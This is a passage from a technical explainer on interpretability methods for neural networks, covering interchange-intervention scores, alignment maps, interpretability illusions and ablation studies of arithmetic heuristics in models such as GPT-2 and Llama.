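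Rotations can reach a much higher IIA than groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained small networks to detect whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For the algorithm that first checks whether each pair is equal, the best groups of neurons reached an IIA of 73% and the best rotations reached 100%, measured on the examples used to learn the rotation.

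The same study also tested a version of BERT that judged sentence pairs differing in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Directions in layer 9 scored 100% on the swap test for the variable "the first word implies the second". But a further rotation split these directions almost perfectly into a code for one word and a code for the other, so layer 9 apparently held both words before the network had computed their relation. A part that holds both words passes the swap test for the relation, so the score doesn't show whether later layers apply a general rule or a stored list of word pairs. In the equality networks, a similar split did no better than chance, so those directions held the relation itself.

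### What a score of 0.78 can mean

Most scores are not perfect. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, show how to get more out of a middling one. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on a logic task with six tokens. Three facts matter:

- o₁: the third and fifth tokens differ
- o₂: the first and sixth tokens differ
- o₃: the second and fourth tokens are the same

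The correct answer is o₅ = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, and the network got it right 99.7% of the time. The formula (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃) always gives the same answer, so accuracy cannot show which formula the network computes.

Li and colleagues began with a deliberately crude hypothesis whose only variable was the answer. Using DAS, they found a nearly perfect site for this variable at the end of the prompt, as expected, and a second site at an earlier token in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78. This might suggest that the earlier site holds the answer in 78% of cases.

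It could also hold something else all the time. Suppose the site holds only o₃, and that the three facts are independent and each true half of the time. The expected score, in a calculation that is not in the paper, is as follows:

- Half of the time, o₃ is true in the source. The swap then makes the network answer "true", which is also what the hypothesis predicts.
- Otherwise, the network's answer depends on whether "o₁ and o₂" is true in the base, while the prediction depends on whether it is true in the source. They agree if it is true in both (¼ × ¼ = 1/16) or false in both (¾ × ¾ = 9/16), which makes 10/16.

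The total is ½ + ½ × 10/16 = 13/16, or about 0.81. A site that never holds the answer would therefore score slightly higher than the site in the experiment.

The same arithmetic gives the scores for other contents. The last column counts only "impactful" swaps, Geiger and colleagues' term for swaps that should change the answer.

| What the site holds | IIA, all swaps | IIA, impactful swaps only |
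|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | 53% | 0% |
| o₁ and o₂ | 63% | 30% |
| o₃ | 81% | 70% |
| the answer, o₅ | 100% | 100% |

A score near 0.5 is therefore no evidence in this task. Leaving out the swaps that should change nothing makes the baseline much clearer.

### Sorting inputs by which swaps work

An average success rate doesn't show which swaps fail. Li and colleagues therefore swapped values between every pair of inputs in a sample and drew a graph of the inputs, joining two with a line if the swap worked in both directions. They then searched for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs were joined.

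If the site holds only o₃, we can predict the graph. Two inputs that agree on "o₁ and o₂" can always swap, while two that disagree can swap in both directions only if o₃ is true in both. The largest group should be the inputs for which "o₁ and o₂" is false, about three quarters of the total. For these inputs the answer equals o₃, so a site that holds o₃ appears to hold the answer.

The search found this division. "o₁ and o₂" was false in one group and true in the other, and swaps mostly worked within each group and failed between them. This pointed to the variable missing from the crude hypothesis, o₄ = o₁ and o₂. The first group provides most of the evidence, because the answer in the second is always "true" and even a site that held no information would pass every swap there.

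Li and colleagues added o₄ to the hypothesis and searched again. Using DAS, they found a nearly perfect site for it in layer 7 and a weaker one in layer 5. When they sorted the inputs by the results of swaps at the weaker site, o₁ was false for every input in one group. This alone is weak evidence, because o₄ is then false for the whole group too, so swapping it should change nothing. But when they searched for each variable directly, they found o₁ at that same site and o₃ at the site where the investigation had started.

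The network thus appears to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃ rather than the equivalent formula, which has no step that computes o₄ alone. The partial rule at the first site turned out to be one branch of a complete algorithm. Finding a heuristic in one part of a network is weak evidence that the whole network runs on heuristics.

The groups could still have been an accident of the sample. To check, Li and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. One used the truth values of o₁, o₂ and o₃, and the other used features of the network's activations. Both classifiers worked, and their predictions largely agreed.

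The idea of sorting inputs goes back to *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), which reports about 7 million swaps in BERT, one for each pair of examples. The largest group in which every swap worked had 98 of the roughly 2,600 examples, and one failed swap was enough to keep an example out. The group was not random, since it contained only 13 of the 69 more specific words in the data. It may be small because BERT followed the algorithm only for some words, or because the swaps were made at a slightly wrong site.

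### Several algorithms for one network

Inputs that one hypothesis fails to explain may fit another. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, each from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible inputs. They tested seven hypotheses at each of the model's 12 layers. In three of the hypotheses, one of the numbers is still separate. In another three, two of the numbers have been added, and in the last, the layer contains the whole sum.

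Each number could be swapped separately up to layer 4, but only the whole sum could be swapped at layer 11. In between, the scores changed gradually, and no hypothesis except the last was fully accurate. Among the sums of two numbers, *x* + *y* did best, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it cannot use *z* when it processes *y*.

The whole-sum hypothesis scored 100% at every layer, including the early ones, before the network had added anything. DAS could choose 256 directions from the activations at all token positions, enough to hold all the information the answer depends on. Swapping them therefore changes the answer for the base input to the answer for the source input, as the hypothesis predicts. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model because it always passes and treats the network as a black box. The crude hypothesis in the logic task was not trivial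 in this sense, because it placed the answer at a single token.

A combined model assigns each input to one hypothesis. For example, inputs with *x* at most 3 might be assigned to the hypothesis that the network adds *x* and *y* first, inputs with *x* from 4 to 6 to the hypothesis that it adds *y* and *z* first, and inputs with larger *x*, where the network's method is unknown, to the trivial model. The explanation's faithfulness is its IIA, and its strength is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength. A greedy search looks for the strongest combination at a required level of faithfulness.

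At layer 7 of the adding network, combinations were stronger than single hypotheses when the required faithfulness was 90% or more. At 80% the difference disappeared, because single hypotheses already covered every input.

The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not ((not X) and Y)". There are 64, because each of the three places for a "not" can be filled or empty, the connective is "and" or "or", and X and Y are each true or false. A network could evaluate an expression from the inside out, or it could first move the outer "not" inwards, which turns the example into "X or (not Y)". At layer 10, when perfect faithfulness was required, single hypotheses covered at most 50% of the inputs. One set of combinations covered 75%, and the best one reported covered 88%.

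The paper does not give the baseline these percentages need. A variable such as "X after its own operator" is true for 32 of the 64 inputs, and the hypothesis predicts that swaps among those 32 leave the answer unchanged. If the swapped directions had no influence on the answer, all of these swaps would pass, and the hypothesis would cover 50% of the inputs. A second variable could then cover half of the rest, for a total of 75%. Directions that do nothing would therefore give the same rise from 50% to 75%, and only the 88% is better than that. This problem is much smaller on the addition task, because at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs share a value of *x* or of *x* + *y*.

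### Three ways to look up a name

Larger language models also switch between methods. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how models answer questions about lists. Suppose the base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" with a question about Tim. The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea" with a question about Ann. Swapping the activations at the last token should change the answer from "tea" to one of three others:

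- "jam", if the activations hold a position, because Ann comes second in the source and the second item in the base is jam;
- "ale", if they hold the name Ann, who loves ale in the base;
- "pie", if they hold a pointer to the word "pie" itself.

The trivial model also predicts "pie", because that is the source's answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a separate experiment to confirm the pointer.

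Earlier work on short lists had supported the position method. With 20 items, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma-2-2B. The position signal there was imprecise and often pointed to a neighbouring item, and the network relied more on the other two methods. A model that combined all three methods matched the network's next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. The same pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

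By sorting inputs, Li and colleagues found where the position method is weak. On lists of ten items, only 24% of pairs could be swapped in both directions. The group in which swaps worked consisted mainly of questions about the first three items and the last one. When they used this rule to select unseen inputs, swaps among those inputs had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%.

The third case, a search for directions in Llama-3.1-8B that hold the language spoken in a city, is less convincing. The IIA was only 14.3%. Sorting produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so directions with no effect would also pass. The groups show that the hypothesis fails for swaps between languages, but they are poor evidence that it holds for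 swaps within a language.

### One algorithm with branches, or many heuristics

An IIA of 70% can therefore come from an algorithm that the network uses on only some inputs, a related variable that it uses on all of them, a badly placed alignment, or partly from swaps that could not fail. *PLOT* (2026) describes even a very high score as support for the hypothesis on the tested pairs, not proof of an exact match. If the alignment map is flexible enough, even a perfect score can be uninformative.

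A network might still be running an algorithm when different hypotheses fit different inputs, because algorithms can branch. A program that tests a condition and then takes one of two routes follows the same steps for every input, provided the test counts as a step. But the division of inputs has to be a real part of the network's computation. A short rule that predicts the right group for new inputs, like the one for list positions, is good evidence that it is. Groups found only by searching over the same swaps used to score them are much weaker evidence, since enough groups can explain any network, at the extreme with a lookup table that gives each input its own hypothesis.

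Whether a mixture of rules counts as a collection of heuristics also depends on whether each rule is correct. Adding *x* + *y* first and adding *y* + *z* first are both correct for all 1,000 inputs. A network that switched between them would be mixing two algorithms, which is untidy but gives no reason to expect errors. The rule "answer o₃", however, gives the wrong answer whenever o₁ and o₂ are true and o₃ is false. A network made up of many rules like that, with no short rule for when each applies, is better called a collection of heuristics. How many rules are too many depends on how long the whole explanation is compared with the inputs it covers.

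The list models fall between a general algorithm and a collection of heuristics. They combine the same three signals throughout, which takes far fewer rules than having one for each position or each name. But the position signal is a heuristic on long lists, and the models add it to the others even where it is unreliable. They are better described as a small collection of overlapping methods than as an algorithm, and a test that used only lists of two or three items would have missed this.

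## Why a high swapping score does not prove the algorithm is there

Swapping tests need an alignment map, and researchers usually train the map until the swaps give the outputs that the proposed algorithm predicts. A high score can therefore come from the map instead of the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be any reversible function, then for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map gives a perfect score.

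### A map that contains the answers

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. One can number the possible inputs in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the activations always identify the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
4. The network is wide and deep enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place of its own, in the right order, with room to spare in each layer.
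5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption sounds demanding, but Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly meet it, if one ignores rounding.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. For example, a network could store all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and never compute a carry. To "find" a carry in it, we assign each input a code number, such as 4738 for 47 + 38 and 4132 for 41 + 32. The map turns the network's activations into two coordinates, each containing the whole code number. We label the first coordinate "carry" because the carry can be worked out from the code number.

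Suppose we replace the first coordinate for 47 + 38 with its value for 41 + 32. This gives the pair (4132, 4738), which no ordinary input produces. The carrying algorithm predicts that this swap changes the answer to 75. The map also has to turn the pair back into activations, and because no input uses this pair, we can choose any unused activations that make the network answer 75. We can do the same for all of the roughly 100 million pairs without running out of unused activations, because activations are real numbers and infinitely many of them lead to each answer. The finished map passes every swap, but only because we built the carrying algorithm's predictions into it.

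### Perfect scores in untrained networks

A map can exist without anyone being able to learn it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They compared non-linear maps, built from small reversible neural networks, with rotations and with sets of single neurons. They first used the task with two pairs of objects, where the network checks whether both pairs match or both differ. In trained networks, rotations scored much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones, while non-linear maps were nearly perfect at every layer. In untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still scored over 80%.

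The second task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable: whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn the task, but non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because these models do not meet its fifth assumption.

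The maps had probably learned the task themselves. Each map was trained on a million swaps. For the smallest untrained model, the map's loss stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly, much as the loss did in the networks that grokked modular addition.

During the training of the largest model, which began to master the task after about 3,000 steps, the swapping score clearly depended on the complexity of the map. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that score only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This suggests that training had made the variable easier to find. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the rotations are more trustworthy here, but say they cannot justify it formally.

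### Existence is not generalisation

One reply, which Sutter and colleagues make themselves, is that the map in their proof has merely memorised the swaps. Their theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

For the task with two pairs of objects, they also tested an algorithm that copies the first object and does all the comparing later. When the non-linear map was trained on 1.28 million swaps, it scored no more than 55% even on those same swaps, where chance is about 50%. When it was trained on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on them, because it had enough capacity to memorise 1,000 swaps but not 1.28 million.

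Testing on new names also distinguished trained from untrained language models. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the map, it failed for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and a rotation scored fairly high.

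But testing on new inputs is not always enough. The score of over 80% on untrained networks was also measured on new inputs, random objects that were not used to train the map. A map that has learned to compare objects can compare new ones too. Held-out inputs therefore need to differ from the training inputs in a way that would make a map's own solution fail, as the new names did.

### One direction that moves the output too far

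Restricting the map to rotations rules out the construction in the proof, but a rotation can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network that outputs its input unchanged. For input *x*, its three hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The signal seems to pass through h₃ alone. Unit h₁ is disconnected, since it never affects the output, and h₂ is dormant, since it would affect the output but is 0 for every input. With base input 3 and source input 7, swapping along the diagonal direction between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden units from (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The swap passes the test without changing h₃, because the difference in h₁ between the two inputs activates h₂.

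Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Earlier work had traced how the model passes on the position of the names and found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, then measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. Removing 100% would leave the model with no preference between the two names.

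| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions in its activations are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect its output. Removing the disconnected part of the direction learned in the MLP eliminated most of that direction's effect, while the direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect.

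In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The tiny network illustrates the first objection. Its hidden state (*x*, 0, *x*) is the sum of (*x*/2, *x*/2, 0) and (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*). The first part contributes *x* to the output and the second contributes nothing, so one can equally say that the diagonal direction carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the tiny network, but argue that in GPT-2 such a description would have to mix the activations of different components.

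Finding a disconnected part in a direction is therefore not enough to show that its swapping score is misleading. The first row of the table is better evidence, since swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, while swapping one direction inside it removed 47% of that preference. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how swapping one direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole MLP. To a first approximation, the effects of parts at right angles add up to the effect of the whole. The rest of the MLP must then have an opposite effect of about 55 points, which is left out when only the one direction is swapped.

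Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of these excesses to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output changed the model's judgement of film reviews three times as much as replacing the entire review. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess. By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 is somewhat inflated, at 141% against 124%.

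### Parasite features

A high swapping score can be misleading even without a disconnected direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader problem, in which an alignment map joins two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes or does not use at all. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other steers the output.

One example uses a rule that no English speaker follows, that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". The model Pythia-1b has some activations that distinguish men from women and others that make a plural verb more likely. A trained map linked the two so that the subject's gender controlled the verb, even in sentences not used to train it. By the standard of the swapping test, the model would have this rule, although it does not follow it in normal use.

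With a linear map, swapping one coordinate changes the activations as follows:

new *h* = h_base + [*r* · (h_source − h_base)] *w*

The swap measures the difference between the two inputs along direction *r* and adds it along direction *w*. These directions are the same in a rotation but can differ in a general linear map. With such a map, the swap can measure gender along one direction, push the activations along another, and amplify the push. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

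#### The carry in Llama-3.1-8B

Carrying in two-digit addition is a more serious case, because a model could plausibly do it. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of these sums right. MIB, a public benchmark for interpretability methods, proposes that the model computes a carry, but rotations did not find one.

Sutter and colleagues tried a slightly richer map, a rotation followed by a linear map that acts on only two of the resulting coordinates. They then swapped the first of the two between addition problems. For example, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In layer 20, such swaps nearly always had the predicted effect.

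To see why, the researchers moved prompts to points across the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. In simplified numbers, sums without a carry lie near (−1, 1) and sums with a carry lie near (1, −1). Moving a prompt near either point does not change its answer. Moving it towards (1, 1) raises the answer by 10, and moving it towards (−1, −1) lowers it by 10. Swapping in the first coordinate from a sum with a carry moves a sum without one from (−1, 1) to (1, 1). This adds 10 as predicted, but sums with a carry do not normally lie at (1, 1). Copying both coordinates would move the sum to (1, −1), where sums with a carry do lie, and the answer should stay the same.

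For comparison, Sutter and colleagues drew the same kind of picture for the rule that singular subjects take singular verbs, which Pythia-1b does follow. In that picture, each group of inputs lay inside the region that produces the matching kind of verb, so the same direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output.

Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional plane from Llama's activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. If the model relied on this plane for the carry, removing it would give every sum the same carry value, and roughly half of the answers should be wrong. They call the result strong evidence, but not proof, that the model does not rely on the plane, because other parts of a model can compensate for a removed one. Llama could still store the carry elsewhere or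 in a non-linear form.

### Controls for a high score

Researchers can restrict the map by choosing the simplest plausible kind before the test, then report how the score changes as they allow more complex ones. This would have flagged the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models, but it does not rule out parasites. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, rotations linked gender to verbs about as well as the more complex maps did. A restriction can also hide a variable that the network stores in a more complex form.

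The same kind of map, trained on the same number of swaps, should score much lower on a network with random weights than on the trained network. If it scores 100% on both, the result is no evidence about what training produced. A large difference still doesn't rule out a parasite, because a trained network has many useful directions that an untrained one lacks, including those that steer its output.

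**Held-out inputs.** The map for the untrained language model failed on new names, but parasites can pass a test on held-out inputs. In another experiment on Llama, Sutter and colleagues made the topic of a review, food or entertainment, control whether the model called it positive or negative. None of the topic words or adjectives in the test had appeared in training, yet the swaps multiplied the odds of the intended label over the other by about 37.

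**Rival algorithms.** *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that one algorithm can fit it in several places. Some rival explanations are compatible. In the equality task, the non-linear maps fitted both an algorithm that compares the two pairs separately and one whose only intermediate variable is the result for the left pair. These are compatible because the first algorithm also includes that variable. Other rivals suggest that the test is much too easy to pass. Sutter and colleagues retrained their map on Llama for each carry value from 1 to 9, instead of the correct 10. If a carry is worth 3, for example, removing it from 27 + 64 should give 88. All nine versions scored at least 96.6%, so the success of the version with 10 is very weak evidence that Llama really carries. A good set of rivals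 should include absurd ones like these.

**Swapping or removing the whole subspace.** If the network uses a variable, swapping the variable's whole subspace should still have an effect, and swapping part of a component should not have a much larger effect than swapping the whole component. Removing the subspace should hurt performance about as much as losing the variable would, and clearly more than removing a random subspace of the same size. The removal test requires a task that the network can already do, so it could not be used to test the rule about men and women.

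## Removing parts of a network and watching how performance falls

In ablation, researchers disable part of a network and see which answers go wrong. This is simpler than swapping because it needs no alignment map. If the network uses the same procedure for every input, removing one step should make every answer that depends on it wrong, a sudden collapse called catastrophic degradation. A collection of heuristics should instead show graceful degradation, losing accuracy gradually as rules are removed, with each removal affecting only the inputs that the rule handled.

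### What goes in place of the removed part

Researchers remove a part of a network by replacing its output with zero (zero ablation), its average over a set of inputs (mean ablation), or its value on another randomly chosen input (resample ablation).

The choice of replacement value affects the result even in the carrying machine. Setting the carry to zero makes the 4,500 sums that need one fail. Setting it to its mean, 0.45, gives the next column a value it never receives in normal use, so the outcome depends on how the machine handles fractions. Using the carry from a random other sum makes about 4,950 sums fail, half because they lose a carry they need and half because they gain an incorrect one.

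Ablating a component replaces its output, which can hurt performance both by removing information and by misleading the rest of the network. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects "deletion" and "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, for the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. Most of the damage that the usual methods measured therefore came from the replacement value, so a collapse in performance after zero ablation may be weak evidence of how much the network needed the component.

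Mean and resample ablation also leave some information in place, because they delete only what varies across the chosen inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. For example, if a neuron signals that a problem is a subtraction, replacing its activation with its average over subtractions preserves that signal, but using its average over all four operations removes it.

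### What the adding machines predict

| Part removed | Sums that fail | Share of all sums |
|---|---|---|
| one entry of the lookup table | 1 | 0.01% |
| one band rule | 25 | 0.25% |
| one last-digit rule | 100 | 1% |
| one digit sum of the carrying machine | 199 | 2% |
| the carry step | 4,500 | 45% |

Losing a step that every input shares, such as the carry, need not bring accuracy down to zero.

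The contrast nearly disappears if we remove many parts at random. The heuristic machine still gets about 81% of sums right after losing a random tenth of its rules, because each sum needs two rules and each rule has a 90% chance of surviving. The carrying machine also gets about 81% right if it loses a random tenth of its digit sums, for the same reason. The table still gets 90% right. A curve of average accuracy against the number of parts removed could therefore show a gradual decline for all three machines, and only removing the carry step would distinguish the carrying machine from the other two.

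### Heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B

The best-known ablation evidence for a bag of heuristics comes from Nikankin and colleagues. They gave Llama3-8B arithmetic problems, each with two numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations, and kept only the problems it answered correctly.

Activation patching pointed to a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in the later layers then produce the answer there. Starting at layer 16, simple classifiers could predict the answer with high accuracy from the activations at that position.

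To check the circuit, the researchers replaced everything outside it with its mean over all arithmetic prompts. They scored the result by NL, the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, which is 1 when the answer is right. Faithfulness is then

F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(full model) − NL(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every component has its mean value. The circuit scored 0.96 on average. That does not mean it got 96% of answers right, since a correct answer that narrowly comes second still has an NL close to 1.

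The researchers then patched the neurons one at a time. For each operation, the 200 most important neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness. That is 3,200 neurons over 16 layers.

To see what these neurons respond to, Nikankin and colleagues drew a heat map for each one, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that responds when one of the numbers is in a certain range shows up as a straight band, and one that responds when the result is in a certain range shows up as a diagonal stripe. One neuron in layer 24 was most active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output vector raised the logits of numbers in that range, which helps the model calculate that 226 − 68 is 158.

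The team defined several types of heuristic by looking at such maps. Some depend on whether one of the numbers, or the result, falls in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder when divided (such as "the first number is even") or matches a digit pattern. Others respond to two equal numbers or, in division, favour a small set of results.

An algorithm then matched neurons to heuristic types. If *k* prompts fit a pattern, it took the *k* prompts on which the neuron was most active and counted how many of them fit the pattern. For neurons that promote answers directly, it instead ranked prompts by the activation multiplied by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives the correct answer. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the neurons matched at least one heuristic.

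The 60% overlap threshold is much stricter for narrow patterns than for broad ones. "The first number is even" fits half of all prompts, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap with it by about 50%. For a range of ten numbers, the overlap by chance would be about 3%. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold as a compromise after estimating the number of wrong matches by hand.

### Two knock-out experiments

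The labels describe when neurons are active, so the researchers used ablation to test whether the neurons affect the answers as the labels imply. They set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero and compared 100 prompts that fit the heuristic with 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other prompts.

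This partial, targeted damage is what we would expect from a collection of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues say accuracy did not fall further because some neurons stay inactive on prompts that fit their pattern, and because the model uses several types of heuristic on each prompt.

In the second experiment, the team listed the heuristics that should apply to each prompt, removed some of the neurons that best matched those heuristics, and checked whether the answer changed. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons from heuristics that should not apply. Accuracy fell much further in all four tested models when the removed neurons came from heuristics that should apply.

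This result is good evidence that different sums depend on different neurons, but the carrying machine would behave the same way. Removing the digit sums 7 + 8 and 4 + 3 spoils its answer to 47 + 38, while removing two other digit sums leaves the answer unchanged. The patterns themselves are stronger evidence for heuristics, but a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 depends on a rough estimate of the result, and its label does not explain how the network gets that estimate. Other papers describe addition in the same model differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), for example, describes separate circuits for each digit position.

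#### Why the heuristics sometimes fail

Llama3-8B answered 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications correctly. To find out why it fails on the rest, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts it answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. The prompts it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of applicable heuristics does not seem to explain the errors. However, those neurons added slightly less to the logit of the correct answer, which suggests that the heuristics were present but too weak. The difference was small, so the evidence for this explanation is modest.

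#### Checkpoints during training

A bag of heuristics could also have replaced an earlier method during training. To check, the researchers examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to the last step, 143,000. The heuristic neurons found in the final model appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, those already present accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average. Removing 25 neurons per layer that matched a prompt brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a separate method that worked without them.

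But Pythia-6.9B is bad at arithmetic. Even when fully trained, it got only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right. Its 75% on division overstates its ability, because half of the division problems had the answer 0. These checkpoints are therefore weak evidence about how a model learns to do arithmetic well.

#### Human categories and multi-digit tokens

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories, so the network may use abstractions that nobody thought to look for. The unmatched neurons might also be heuristics of an unrecognised kind. The researchers add that models that use one token per digit might work differently.

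A follow-up suggests that the heuristic neurons are at least not specific to one way of writing an arithmetic problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied three Llama models and found neurons that each model uses for symbolic problems, Python code and word problems alike. Removing these shared neurons quickly reduced faithfulness, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

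They also copied the shared neurons' activations from a correct run to a run in which the model got the same problem wrong in another format. This corrected over 97% of errors in addition and subtraction. However, the copied activations come from layers where the answer is already forming, so copying them may just transfer the answer. The result shows that the neurons matter in every format, but they could work either as separate rules or as parts of one procedure.

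### Algorithms that fail gently

An algorithm can degrade gracefully if the network runs several copies of it. Suppose the carrying machine computes the carry three times and takes a majority vote. Setting one copy to zero has no effect, and setting two to zero makes 4,500 sums fail. With more copies, a long series of single removals would reveal no important parts.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-2's induction heads, which are attention heads that help the model continue a repeated passage. Removing the whole group of heads connected with this task reduced the ability by far more than the sum of the losses from removing its subgroups separately. Later parts of the network can also compensate for a removed part, which hides its importance in a different way.

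The same algorithm can also look fragile or robust depending on how training spread it over the neurons and the order in which they are removed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares networks that do addition modulo 31 by the same algorithm. In some, the algorithm is concentrated in a few neurons, and in others it is spread evenly. The spread-out networks stayed accurate longer when the neurons with the largest output weights were removed first. When the smallest were removed first, the concentrated networks kept over 90% accuracy until 62% of their neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the spread-out ones.

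Older experiments with image classifiers found the reverse of the simple prediction. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues trained some networks on partly random labels, which the networks could only memorise. They then removed units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images. The memorising networks lost accuracy faster than those trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same true labels, the five that generalised best also lost accuracy more slowly than the five that generalised worst.

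Their explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to affect something important. A lookup table with one entry per neuron would lose one answer for each neuron removed, but a trained network can spread each memorised answer over many neurons that also store other answers.

Morcos and colleagues also trained networks with dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. Even networks trained on random labels then tolerated the removal of up to about that share of their neurons. Beyond that point, they lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels. A slow loss of accuracy over the first 20% of removals might therefore result from training with 20% dropout.

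### Heuristics that fail together

A collection of heuristics can also fail all at once if its members share an input. All 500 rules of the heuristic machine use both numbers, so losing the first number disables them all.

Llama3-8B has such a bottleneck. Nikankin and colleagues identified three attention heads that matter for all four arithmetic operations. One copies the first number to the last position, another copies the operator there, and the third copies the second number. The heuristic neurons use the information these heads copy.

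*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut its arithmetic performance by about 60% with zero ablation and 55% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads made almost no difference. Performance would fall in the same way whether the five heads copied information to a carrying algorithm or to a bag of heuristics, so this experiment alone can't show that the model runs a single procedure for arithmetic.

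Removing part of a network can lower performance on a task by damaging the model's general abilities. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling three neurons crippled Gemma-7B's language abilities. Such a model would also fail at arithmetic, whatever method it had used. Testing the model on unrelated tasks after the removal helps detect this kind of general damage. Removing the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B passes this check because it lowered general performance by only about 1%.

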